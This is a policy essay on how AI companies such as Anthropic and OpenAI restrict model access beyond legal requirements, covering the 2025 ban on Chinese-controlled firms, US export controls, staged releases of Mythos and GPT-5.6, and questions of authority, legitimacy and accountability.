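# When AI Companies Restrict Access Beyond What the Law Requires: Authority, Legitimacy and Accountability

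## When a company refuses more than the law requires

In September 2025 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, stopped serving Chinese-controlled businesses anywhere in the world, though no American law required this. It aimed to keep a US adversary from advancing in AI and threatening national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Governments usually pursue such aims themselves, with sanctions and export licences.

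A company that develops the most capable AI models and decides who may use them (a *lab*) can refuse customers, countries or uses that the law allows. Such a refusal is a *discretionary restriction*, whatever the motive. Some of these restrictions have little effect outside the company. Others have much the same effect as a foreign policy, which raises the questions of who gave the company the right to impose them and who can hold it accountable for the results.

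### How a lab controls access

A lab can refuse service so easily because it delivers the model over the internet. Most customers of Claude or ChatGPT never hold a copy. They send requests to servers that the lab owns or rents, either in an app or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use the model. The lab can end the service by closing the account. A maker of machine tools can't cut off a customer this way once the tool has shipped, and neither can a developer that lets anyone download its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

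The outermost control is a list of countries. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* names the places where customers may use the company's API and warns that accounts elsewhere risk suspension. OpenAI does not list the places it excludes or explain why it excludes them. Cuba, Iran and North Korea are missing, as expected, because the United States embargoes all three. Mainland China and Hong Kong are also missing, although American companies may lawfully do a great deal of business in both. Each missing place is an *unsupported region*, a place from which the lab's terms forbid use of its products.

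Anthropic's list, in *Where can I access Claude?*, differs slightly from OpenAI's. It omits Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, all of which OpenAI supports. Both companies are subject to the same American law, so at least one of the lists probably reflects something besides the law. The reason may be mundane, such as payment fraud or too few customers to justify the legal work.

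A country list does little against people who disguise where they are, so labs also check who the customer is. Anthropic's *Identity verification* describes how an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds a government document and a selfie; photocopies and student cards do not count. Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent abuse, enforce its own policies and meet legal obligations, as quoted in TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. The same check therefore serves both the law and the company's preferences. Businesses are also checked for ownership, and Anthropic's 2025 rule covers any firm more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions.

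Customers who gain access must follow usage rules set by contract. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a person who uses the service accepts both the terms and a separate usage policy. Software does much of the enforcement. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers, small AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. For Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, because a wide margin makes real misuse harder. A company can therefore restrict lawful use through a technical setting that customers never see.

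The last control is *staged access*, which means releasing a model first to chosen organisations and only later, or never, to everyone. Mythos 5 was built on the same underlying model as the publicly released Fable 5 but had fewer safeguards. It went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

### The legal baseline, and how it moves

Whether a restriction is discretionary depends on the *legal baseline*, meaning what the law at the time required the company to refuse. For American labs, the main rules are sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular people, companies or countries, and *export controls*, which require a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people.

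For most of this period, export controls required little of a lab that only answered requests over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, had long held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes that history. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put controls on the weights of certain models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim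 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The legal baseline rose sharply on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce has often sent private letters of this kind, usually to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter treated remote access as an export, contradicting three BIS opinions still on the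 bureau's website, while Congress was considering a bill to grant Commerce the power it was already using.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. So refusing Fable 5 to a customer in Paris would have been voluntary on 11 June, legally required a week later, and voluntary again in July. The legal baseline has remained unsettled since then. According to BIS (2026), the November 2026 rule deals with remote access to advanced chips and servers. Wiley's lawyers think it narrows the old position on remote software but doesn't entirely overturn it.

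### Refusals that look alike

When an AI company blocks an account, the customer cannot tell why. The company may be obeying a rule. It may be engaging in *overcompliance*, which means applying a sanctions or export rule, out of caution, to people, dealings or companies that the rule does not cover. Or it may have its own political or ethical reasons.

The law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier, in *Sanctions Overcompliance* (2023), describes three ways companies do more than sanctions require. A bank may end all business with a Russian bank when the sanctions forbid only certain accounts. It may drop a company that is not a target because one of the company's executives is. Or a European firm may follow American sanctions that do not bind it. Verdier thinks much of this is rational. For example, a Russian joint venture of an American manufacturer may lawfully sell to sanctioned Russian buyers,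 but if its chief executive is American, she may not take part in those sales. Nobody can be sure whether recusing herself would satisfy the US Treasury, and many firms in that position would rather leave. Officials have reason to keep some of the uncertainty, since clearer rules can be easier to evade. *De-risking* is a blunter form of the same caution, in which a company drops a whole class of customers to avoid the cost of telling lawful ones from unlawful ones.

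Verdier defines overcompliance as holding back from an "otherwise desirable" transaction, which suggests a way to tell caution from principle. If a reliable lawyer assured a company that a sale was legal, a company that was only being cautious would make the sale, while one acting on principle would still refuse. Outsiders can rarely run this test, but they can watch what a company does when the law becomes clearer or looser. Some cases will remain unclear because a company may have both motives. Verdier includes the hundreds of multinationals that left Russia in 2022 in his discussion of overcompliance, and lists concern for reputation among the causes. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) likewise cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" in its first sentence and democratic interests a few lines later.

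A single shutdown can also involve both compliance and overcompliance. The June letter required Anthropic to keep foreigners out. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It was obeying the order when it cut off French users. Cutting off American users was overcompliance because the order didn't cover them, though neither excessive caution nor politics had much to do with it.

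Informal government pressure makes a fourth category, in which no law requires the restriction but the company is not acting freely. In late June 2026, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company gave officials the names of proposed customers and that officials responded with feedback. To outsiders, the launch resembled Anthropic's in April, when, according to The Information, that company shared an earlier Mythos model only with select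 partners.

OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it also objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", but said it was complying because this seemed the quickest route to a wide release. A company could freely agree to a request for that reason. But the request came less than two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's best models offline, so any lab considering a government request that month knew that the government had recently used compulsion. The GPT-5.6 limit therefore should not be attributed to OpenAI or the government alone.

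### What the law settles

In the United States, foreign policy belongs to the federal government, and the courts have enforced this against the states. The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's June 2000 decision in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law that generally barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma (Myanmar), then under military rule. Three months later Congress passed its own, milder sanctions and gave the President power to tighten or waive them. A trade association with 34 members on the Massachusetts blacklist sued and won in every court that heard the case.

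Justice David Souter's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, found that the state law interfered with the federal one in three ways. It had no provision for ending the sanctions, so it took away leverage that Congress had meant the President to have. It penalized business that Congress had chosen not to restrict. It also hampered diplomacy, where the President was supposed to speak for the nation "with one voice". Foreign governments had protested formally and complained to the World Trade Organization. Massachusetts argued that both laws had the same goal, but the Court held that this did not resolve the conflict between their means.

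The ruling is narrower than this suggests. It rested on the overlap between two statutes, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, complained in *Foreign Affairs, Federalism, and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000) that it left the larger constitutional questions open. More importantly here, it does not apply to private companies, because federal law displaces conflicting state law, and a company's decision not to sell is not a law. The ordinary American rule, which the Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* in 1919, is that a business with no monopolistic purpose may choose whom to deal with. But civil-rights law forbids refusals based on race, antitrust law forbids some joint boycotts by competitors, and certain foreign laws penalise refusals that American law permits. Outside these exceptions, a lab that turns away a lawful customer has usually broken no American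 law.

Still, part of Souter's reasoning applies uncomfortably well to a lab. He wrote that the President bargains best when he can offer access to the whole national economy. If a lab refuses to serve China on its own initiative, the President has less to offer, and he cannot restore that access by waiving a sanction, because no sanction exists. The comparison has limits, since Massachusetts was acting as a government and spending public money, while a company commits only itself.

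The difference matters more when the refused customer cannot easily go elsewhere. A shop's refusal does little harm when there is another shop across the road. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that large technology firms could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. It leaves open whether firms or the state should govern AI. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, traces the problem to the fact that private labs built the leading AI models with private money and outside any public framework, whereas the American state designed the foundations of the internet. Neither work shows that a given refusal does serious harm, and for some tasks a customer can easily find a substitute. When Anthropic investigated the security report that had led to the June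 letter, it found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5.

### Authority, legitimacy and accountability

The freedom to refuse answers a question about legality. What it leaves open is easier to discuss with three words kept apart.

*Authority* is the source of a claimed right to decide, such as ownership, a contract, a law or a public mandate. A lab can easily cite ownership and contract. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic appealed to something broader when it called on AI companies to ensure that the technology would "serve US and allied strategic interests". A company that owns the servers has the right to decide who uses them, but no special standing to decide what those interests are. Like a citizen, it may still hold a view about them and act on it.

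*Legitimacy* can mean having the right to make a decision for others (the normative sense) or being accepted as having that right (the descriptive sense). Philosophers disagree about what confers the right. A lab's rule may be popular with its American customers and resented by a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore. Those reactions show who accepts the lab's decision, but they don't prove that the lab had or lacked the right to make it.

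The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. Decisions have *input legitimacy* if the people under them took part in making them, directly or through representatives, and *output legitimacy* if they solve problems that those people share. A lab's refusals have little input legitimacy. The firm in Singapore had no say in Anthropic's terms, and neither did the American voter in whose interest Anthropic was supposedly acting. Defenders of a refusal therefore have to rely mostly on output legitimacy, by arguing that keeping a powerful model from a hostile army makes people safer. They need evidence that the refusal worked. They also need to show who is safer, because the excluded customer loses access to the model and may share little of the benefit.

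*Accountability* means having to give reasons to someone who can question, reverse or penalise the decision. Publishing an explanation is only the first part. Anthropic gave reasons for its 2025 ban, while OpenAI's country list includes none, but a company that posts its reasons on its website is not thereby obliged to consider replies.

Five questions bring these ideas down to particular cases:

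1. What did the law require at the time?
2. What did the company add?
3. Who decided, and on what stated ground?
4. Who bore the cost, and could they contest it?
5. What happened next?

The first three questions are easy to answer for the GPT-5.6 preview. The law required no limit, and OpenAI accepted one at the request of White House officials who cited security. The fourth is harder. Commerce's letter to Anthropic at least gave harmed customers an order to challenge, and Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to have it set aside. A business left off OpenAI's list had no such order. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan objected that such a system has no published criteria and no appeal, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" licensing regime. The fifth question weakens the complaint, at least for this model.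 OpenAI had promised a short limit, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

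## Anthropic's 2025 ban on companies controlled from unsupported regions

Until September 2025, Anthropic decided who could use Claude mainly by the customer's location. Some Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries in countries that Anthropic supported. On 4 September, Anthropic extended its ban to any organisation controlled from an unsupported region, wherever that organisation operates. A lawyer quoted by TRT World called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

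### What the law required

No American law stopped Anthropic from selling Claude to an ordinary Chinese-owned company in Singapore. Several rules came close to prohibiting such sales, including one whose legal status was unusual.

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It had wide exceptions, including one for closed models weaker than the best models whose weights anyone could download, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. The Commerce Department decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule but did not repeal it, so it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the order not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury told exporters that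 the Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect, and reminded them that the government has five years to pursue violations.

None of this mattered much for Anthropic's ban. Customers who send requests to Claude never receive the weights, so selling them subscriptions would probably have been lawful even if Commerce had fully enforced the rule.

Commerce's other rules depended on who the customer was and what it meant to do. Its catch-all controls require a licence, even for items that normally need none, when the exporter knows of certain weapons or military-intelligence uses. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2025), Commerce stressed these controls in May 2025 when it warned companies about chips used to train AI models. Commerce also requires a licence to send American goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on its Entity List. In early September 2025, a listing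 applied to the named company and its branches but not to subsidiaries that were separate legal entities. Since BIS did not regard remote use of software as an export, even a listed company could arguably use Claude without a licence.

Sanctions were stricter because they also cover services. The Treasury forbids Americans to deal with people and companies whose property it has blocked, and companies those people own. It also bars most business with Iran, Cuba and North Korea, so Anthropic's ban added little for a company run from Tehran. But the Treasury had not blocked Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, the companies The Decoder named as likely to be affected. The ban was a discretionary restriction for them and for any smaller Chinese-owned firm with no blocked owners or known military customers.

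### The test of control

In its announcement, Anthropic bars organisations from using its products if their ownership structures "subject them to control" from a place where it does not offer those products. This includes entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

A majority stake is enough to exclude a firm, but the word "includes" means that a smaller one may be enough too. A Beijing company that held 40% of a Singapore firm and appointed most of its board would control it in the ordinary sense. Anthropic did not define control or list the signs of it, so a firm in that position has to guess whether the ban applies.

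The 50% example also covers only firms owned by companies. If a woman in Shanghai owns all of a Singapore firm herself, the example does not cover it, though the general test probably does because she runs the firm from China. If she moves to Singapore and keeps her Chinese passport, neither sentence clearly excludes her firm.

The policy covers every unsupported region, although Anthropic justified it by citing authoritarian governments and their intelligence services and named only China as an example. Anthropic's list of supported countries also omits the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so a Brussels firm with a parent company there loses access under a rule written with different companies in mind.

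Anthropic imposes these restrictions by contract. Its commercial terms allow business customers and their users to use the service only if they comply with a separate Supported Regions Policy. The company can therefore exclude a new class of customers by changing its own rules, without needing a licence or statute.

### Counting the owners

Ownership percentages can be ambiguous when a firm's owners have owners of their own. Suppose a Beijing company owns 25% of a Singapore firm, and a holding company owns another 30%. Chinese companies own 60% of the holding company. Singaporean investors own the rest of both the firm and the holding company.

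Multiplying the shares along the chain gives the Chinese owners' economic interest, which is roughly the part of each dollar of profit that belongs to them:

25% + (60% × 30%) = 25% + 18% = 43%

On that count the firm may use Claude. But whoever holds 60% of the holding company can usually decide how it votes all of its shares in the Singapore firm. Counting the holding company's whole stake gives a different answer:

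25% + 30% = 55%

Now the firm loses access.

For sanctions, the Treasury has long used a 50 percent rule, which treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC (2014), the Treasury office that administers sanctions, explained that indirect ownership means owning shares through another company in which blocked persons hold at least half. If all the Chinese owners in the example were under blocking sanctions, the Treasury would add 25% and 30% to get 55%, and treat the Singapore firm as blocked. If the Chinese share of the holding company fell from 60% to 49%, the Treasury would count none of the holding company's stake and the total would drop to 25%, although multiplying the stakes along the ownership chain would still give a total of almost 40%.

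Anthropic wrote only "directly or indirectly" and did not say how it counts indirect stakes. Counting whole stakes seems to suit the policy better, since the policy is about control rather than profits. Anthropic also did not say whether it adds together the stakes of unrelated Chinese owners, which matters because no single owner in the example comes near half. If the holding company had its headquarters in Hong Kong, it would itself be a company from an unsupported region, and its full 30% would count no matter who owned it.

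The thresholds also differ slightly, since the Treasury's rule covers ownership of 50% or more and Anthropic's example covers only ownership above 50%. An equal joint venture between a Chinese company and a Dutch one therefore falls outside Anthropic's example, though the general test of control might still cover it.

The Treasury now relies less on ownership percentages alone. In newer guidance, it tells companies to look at "underlying practical and economic realities", and Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes the 50% figure as now a minimum for corporate checks. This brings the Treasury closer to Anthropic's vaguer language about control. The vagueness makes both rules harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for honest companies to tell whether the rules cover them.

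### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave five reasons for the ban. Some concern national security and some concern commerce, and the last is political.

Anthropic's first argument was that companies controlled by a government like China's face legal requirements to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. This national-security concern explains why the policy is based on ownership rather than conduct, since a subsidiary that has done nothing wrong can still receive an order through its parent. Anthropic named no particular law, but China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The argument is less clear about how access to Claude adds to the danger. A Chinese-owned payroll company in Singapore holds the same personal data whether or not it uses Claude, so its access becomes a security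 problem only if the Chinese state wants something the model can produce.

Anthropic's next reason is that excluded companies could build applications that end up serving "adversarial military and intelligence services and broader authoritarian objectives". Military and intelligence use is the usual ground for export controls, but "broader authoritarian objectives" is a much wider category. It would include censorship software, and perhaps a good deal of ordinary government work in an authoritarian country.

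*Distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises both security and commercial concerns. It could give an adversary's army a better model and Anthropic's competitors a cheap one. Anthropic could also have made a safety argument, that a copied model may not keep the original's safeguards, but it did not do so in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a version of that argument in April 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the guardrails he worried about losing were meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

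The fourth reason is commercial. Anthropic objected that Chinese companies could use its models "to compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries, a group that includes Anthropic. American officials often treat technological leadership as a security matter, and they may be right to, but a business that makes this argument about its own market is also asking for protection from rivals. Many software companies forbid customers to build competing products with their services, but they apply that rule to all customers, regardless of country.

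Finally, Anthropic wrote that the change would better fit its commitment to making AI "advance democratic interests". This reason concerns which political systems should gain from the technology, not the risk of a particular sale. Anthropic also called for strong export controls in the announcement, and Bloomberg Government noted that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued for technology sanctions on China, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an advanced model early in 2025. Anthropic was therefore applying to its own customers a policy much like the one it wanted the government to adopt.

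Anthropic's justification for the ban hardly involves safety in the narrower sense, meaning the risk that a model makes a dangerous mistake or helps a criminal. Those risks would be the same with an American customer.

### Where others draw the line

Other American companies restrict Chinese use by location. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China and other unsupported places that it would begin blocking their API traffic on 9 July, enforcing its existing list of supported countries. A Chinese group's subsidiary in a supported country could still become a customer. Google has also left mainland China and Hong Kong off the list of places where developers may use its Gemini models. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, said in 2024 that eligible customers in China could keep using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, which would run them in data centres outside the country.

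According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic described itself in July 2026 as the only frontier AI company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad. If that is true, competitors subject to the same laws had not concluded that those laws, or the danger as they saw it, required them to ban customers based on who owns them.

The US government briefly adopted an ownership test. On 29 September 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations, alone or together. On 10 November, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). This restored the old standard, under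 which a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company is not covered unless BIS lists it too (Arnold & Porter, 2025). The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but days earlier BIS extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

The government's ownership rule was in force for six weeks before the government used it to bargain in trade talks. Anthropic's ban stayed in place throughout, and the President could not bargain with it in the way Souter valued in *Crosby*. Any resulting loss of leverage did not prevent the trade deal.

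In November 2026 Commerce moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's approach, though for chips rather than models. Under its new rule, Morrison Foerster explained, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to certain companies. The rule applies when the company receiving the computing power, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the parent is not on any list.

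| Rule | Owners that count | Test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Companies headquartered in any unsupported region | Control, of which more than 50% ownership is one example | In force |
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | People and companies under blocking sanctions | 50% or more, added together | In force |
| Commerce's Affiliates Rule | Organisations on the Entity List and certain other lists | 50% or more, added together | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
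| Commerce's remote-access chip rule | Companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Being the ultimate parent | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### What followed

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion at the time. The revenue estimate comes from the company and assumes that the excluded customers left, but some did not.

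*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) named Ant Group and ByteDance among the Chinese companies that reportedly still had access to Claude in the summer of 2026. Anthropic responded by increasing monitoring and closing more accounts. A Financial Times investigation, as summarised by The Free Press Journal, found that the companies had broken Anthropic's terms but reportedly no American or Chinese law. This is further evidence of how far the ban goes beyond what the law requires. Because officials have no law to enforce here, Anthropic also has to police the ban by itself.

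Anthropic's worry about distillation gained official support in September 2026, when three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said this copying was the core of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

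OpenAI and Anthropic had both made similar accusations earlier in the year, which helped the agencies reach this view. The agencies were careless with some details. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until the end of September 2025. This error casts doubt on the chronology more than on the general charge, which rests on the conduct of six companies over nearly two years.

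If the charge is true, it supports the ban by showing that the danger Anthropic described was real, but it also counts against the ban because the copying continued. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released nine months after the announcement. Moonshot is based in Beijing, so Anthropic's country list excluded it even before the ownership rule existed, and neither measure kept it out. The ban may still have made copying slower or more expensive, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much without figures for Chinese use before and after September 2025.

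In the advisory, the agencies recommended better detection and more information sharing, but they added no legal requirements and did not forbid sales to Chinese-owned companies. They complained in part that the Chinese companies had violated American companies' terms of use, so rules that a few businesses wrote for their own customers became part of the US government's case against foreign firms.

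China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called distillation a common practice and accused Washington of seeking technological hegemony and suppressing competition. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, added that the ministry saw a double standard, because American developers use the technique too. The ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies. Distillation is common, as the ministry said, and the American agencies themselves called it legitimate and useful. The two governments disagree about whether developers may use it on a competitor's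 model without permission and on this scale.

### Ownership and nationality as signs of risk

The best argument for the ban is that Anthropic can roughly determine who owns a customer from company records, but cannot see the customer's dealings with the Chinese state. By the time it discovers misuse, the customer already has the outputs. Ownership also matters because a parent company can pass on a government's demands even if its subsidiary objects. The Treasury Department uses ownership for similar reasons, and the Commerce Department has tried to. Anthropic also gave up revenue, which makes the policy harder to dismiss as protectionism.

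But the Treasury's rule and the Affiliates Rule apply only to companies owned by organisations that the government has already judged a threat and listed. A listed company can also ask Commerce to remove it, and the notice in the Federal Register (2025) estimates that the paperwork takes about 15 hours. Anthropic treats every Chinese parent alike. A hotel group in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner loses access and cannot regain it by proving that it only wants help with bookings. A firm with 45% Chinese ownership and a contract with the Chinese army falls below the 50% ownership that Anthropic gives as an example of control, so Anthropic would have to discover the contract or some other sign of control to exclude it.

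The criticism is much stronger for the hotel than for Alibaba, since Alibaba develops AI models and has been accused of copying Claude. Anthropic could have written a narrower rule for companies that build AI or supply security services, but it would then have had to investigate thousands of customers one at a time. Dropping the whole class of customers to avoid that expense is de-risking, even if Anthropic also had political motives.

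A person's nationality is a worse guide to control from an unsupported region than a company's ownership is. Someone who left Russia for Berlin because of the war has the same passport as an official in Moscow. Anthropic's 2025 announcement does not mention nationality, but Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints that the company had closed accounts after their owners proved their identity with Russian documents. The US government also used nationality as a crude measure in its June 2026 export-control order on foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

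Confusion about the rules made the complaints harder to judge. In November 2026 Russian media and Telegram channels reported that Anthropic would soon cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) described this as a tightening of the rules from 12 November that also covered access through cloud platforms. A revised usage policy, announced a month earlier in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), took effect that day. But the exclusion of Russian-controlled companies was already more than a year old, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out, and many of the people it covered had evidently never heard of it.

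Users with Chinese passports reported mixed results that month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one user who passed a review with a Chinese passport but later lost access, and others who kept using Claude after the same check. These reports are hard to reconcile with a blanket ban on Chinese citizens. Anthropic may have treated a passport as one warning sign among several, or it may simply have been inconsistent. The reports are users' own accounts, and by 12 November Anthropic had released no figures on how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed.

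## Which countries could use Claude Mythos in 2026, and who decided

Anthropic imposed its 2025 ownership ban on its own initiative. It also acted alone in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to about 50 organisations and withheld it from everyone else. The White House soon objected to its plans for adding more, and by late June federal officials were approving users themselves. As far as outsiders can tell, these were the main decisions:

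| Date (2026) | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Give Mythos Preview to about 50 mostly American organisations | Anthropic |
| April and May | Leave EU bodies out | Anthropic; Washington's part is unclear |
| Spring | Oppose adding about 70 companies | White House, without an order |
| 2 June | Add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Anthropic, after talks with the government |
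| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department |
| 12 June | Switch both models off for everyone | Anthropic, to comply with the order |
| 26 June | Let more than 100 US organisations have Mythos 5 | Commerce Department |
| 30 June | Withdraw the order | Commerce Department, after negotiations |
| From July | Choose when partners abroad get Mythos 5 | Anthropic, in coordination with the government |
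| 30 November | Pause the general release of new frontier models | Anthropic |

### The first 50 organisations

In tests, the preview version of Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Such a model can help companies repair their software, but it can also help criminals break into it. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model first to organisations whose software many others depend on, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became common. By Anthropic's count in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months.

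No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. Unlike the ownership ban, the restriction shut out nearly every American company too, but its effects still differed by country because most of the organisations Anthropic chose were American. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase among them, and reports that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences against the model.

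Anthropic struggled to restrict Mythos to approved users even at this scale. The Next Web reported that a small group from a private online forum accessed the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

### The White House objects

When Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, the Trump administration told the company it opposed the plan. Officials worried about misuse, and also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects secret government networks, was already using it. In objecting over computing power, the administration was acting partly like a customer protecting its own access.

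The administration issued no order, and Anthropic was legally free to go ahead. Anthropic declined to comment on the objection and did not announce an expansion until June, so it is unclear whether the 70 companies were waiting for Anthropic or for the administration. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, which may have made it reluctant to start another.

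### Europe waits while Britain tests

The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for access to Mythos for weeks without success. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, was able to test Mythos.

Schaefer reports two possible explanations. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, thought Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. The British institute had a record of such work, while the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, was untested. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, suggested that the US government might be limiting access. Law's explanation fits the British case more easily, since a general policy against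 sharing the model with foreigners would have excluded the British too. But the US government may well have trusted a close intelligence ally more than it trusted the EU, and both explanations could be true.

The Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection held a hearing about Mythos on 6 May. Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The officials who attended were calmer than many MEPs. Hans de Vries, a former member of the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said that companies were already patching their software successfully with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou of the Commission wanted governments to focus on the basics, including a cybersecurity directive that 21 of the 27 member states had written into national law.

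Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that banks had more reason to worry. They run old software and depend closely on each other, so a failure at one can spread to others, and the largest American banks already had Mythos. Europe's loss was therefore probably real but hard to measure. It depended on how many flaws Mythos would have found that weaker models missed, and whether attackers found them first.

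In May, OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that labs like his should not be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The argument suited OpenAI, which was trying to win over governments that Anthropic had turned away, but it was also a fair criticism of how Mythos had been shared until then.

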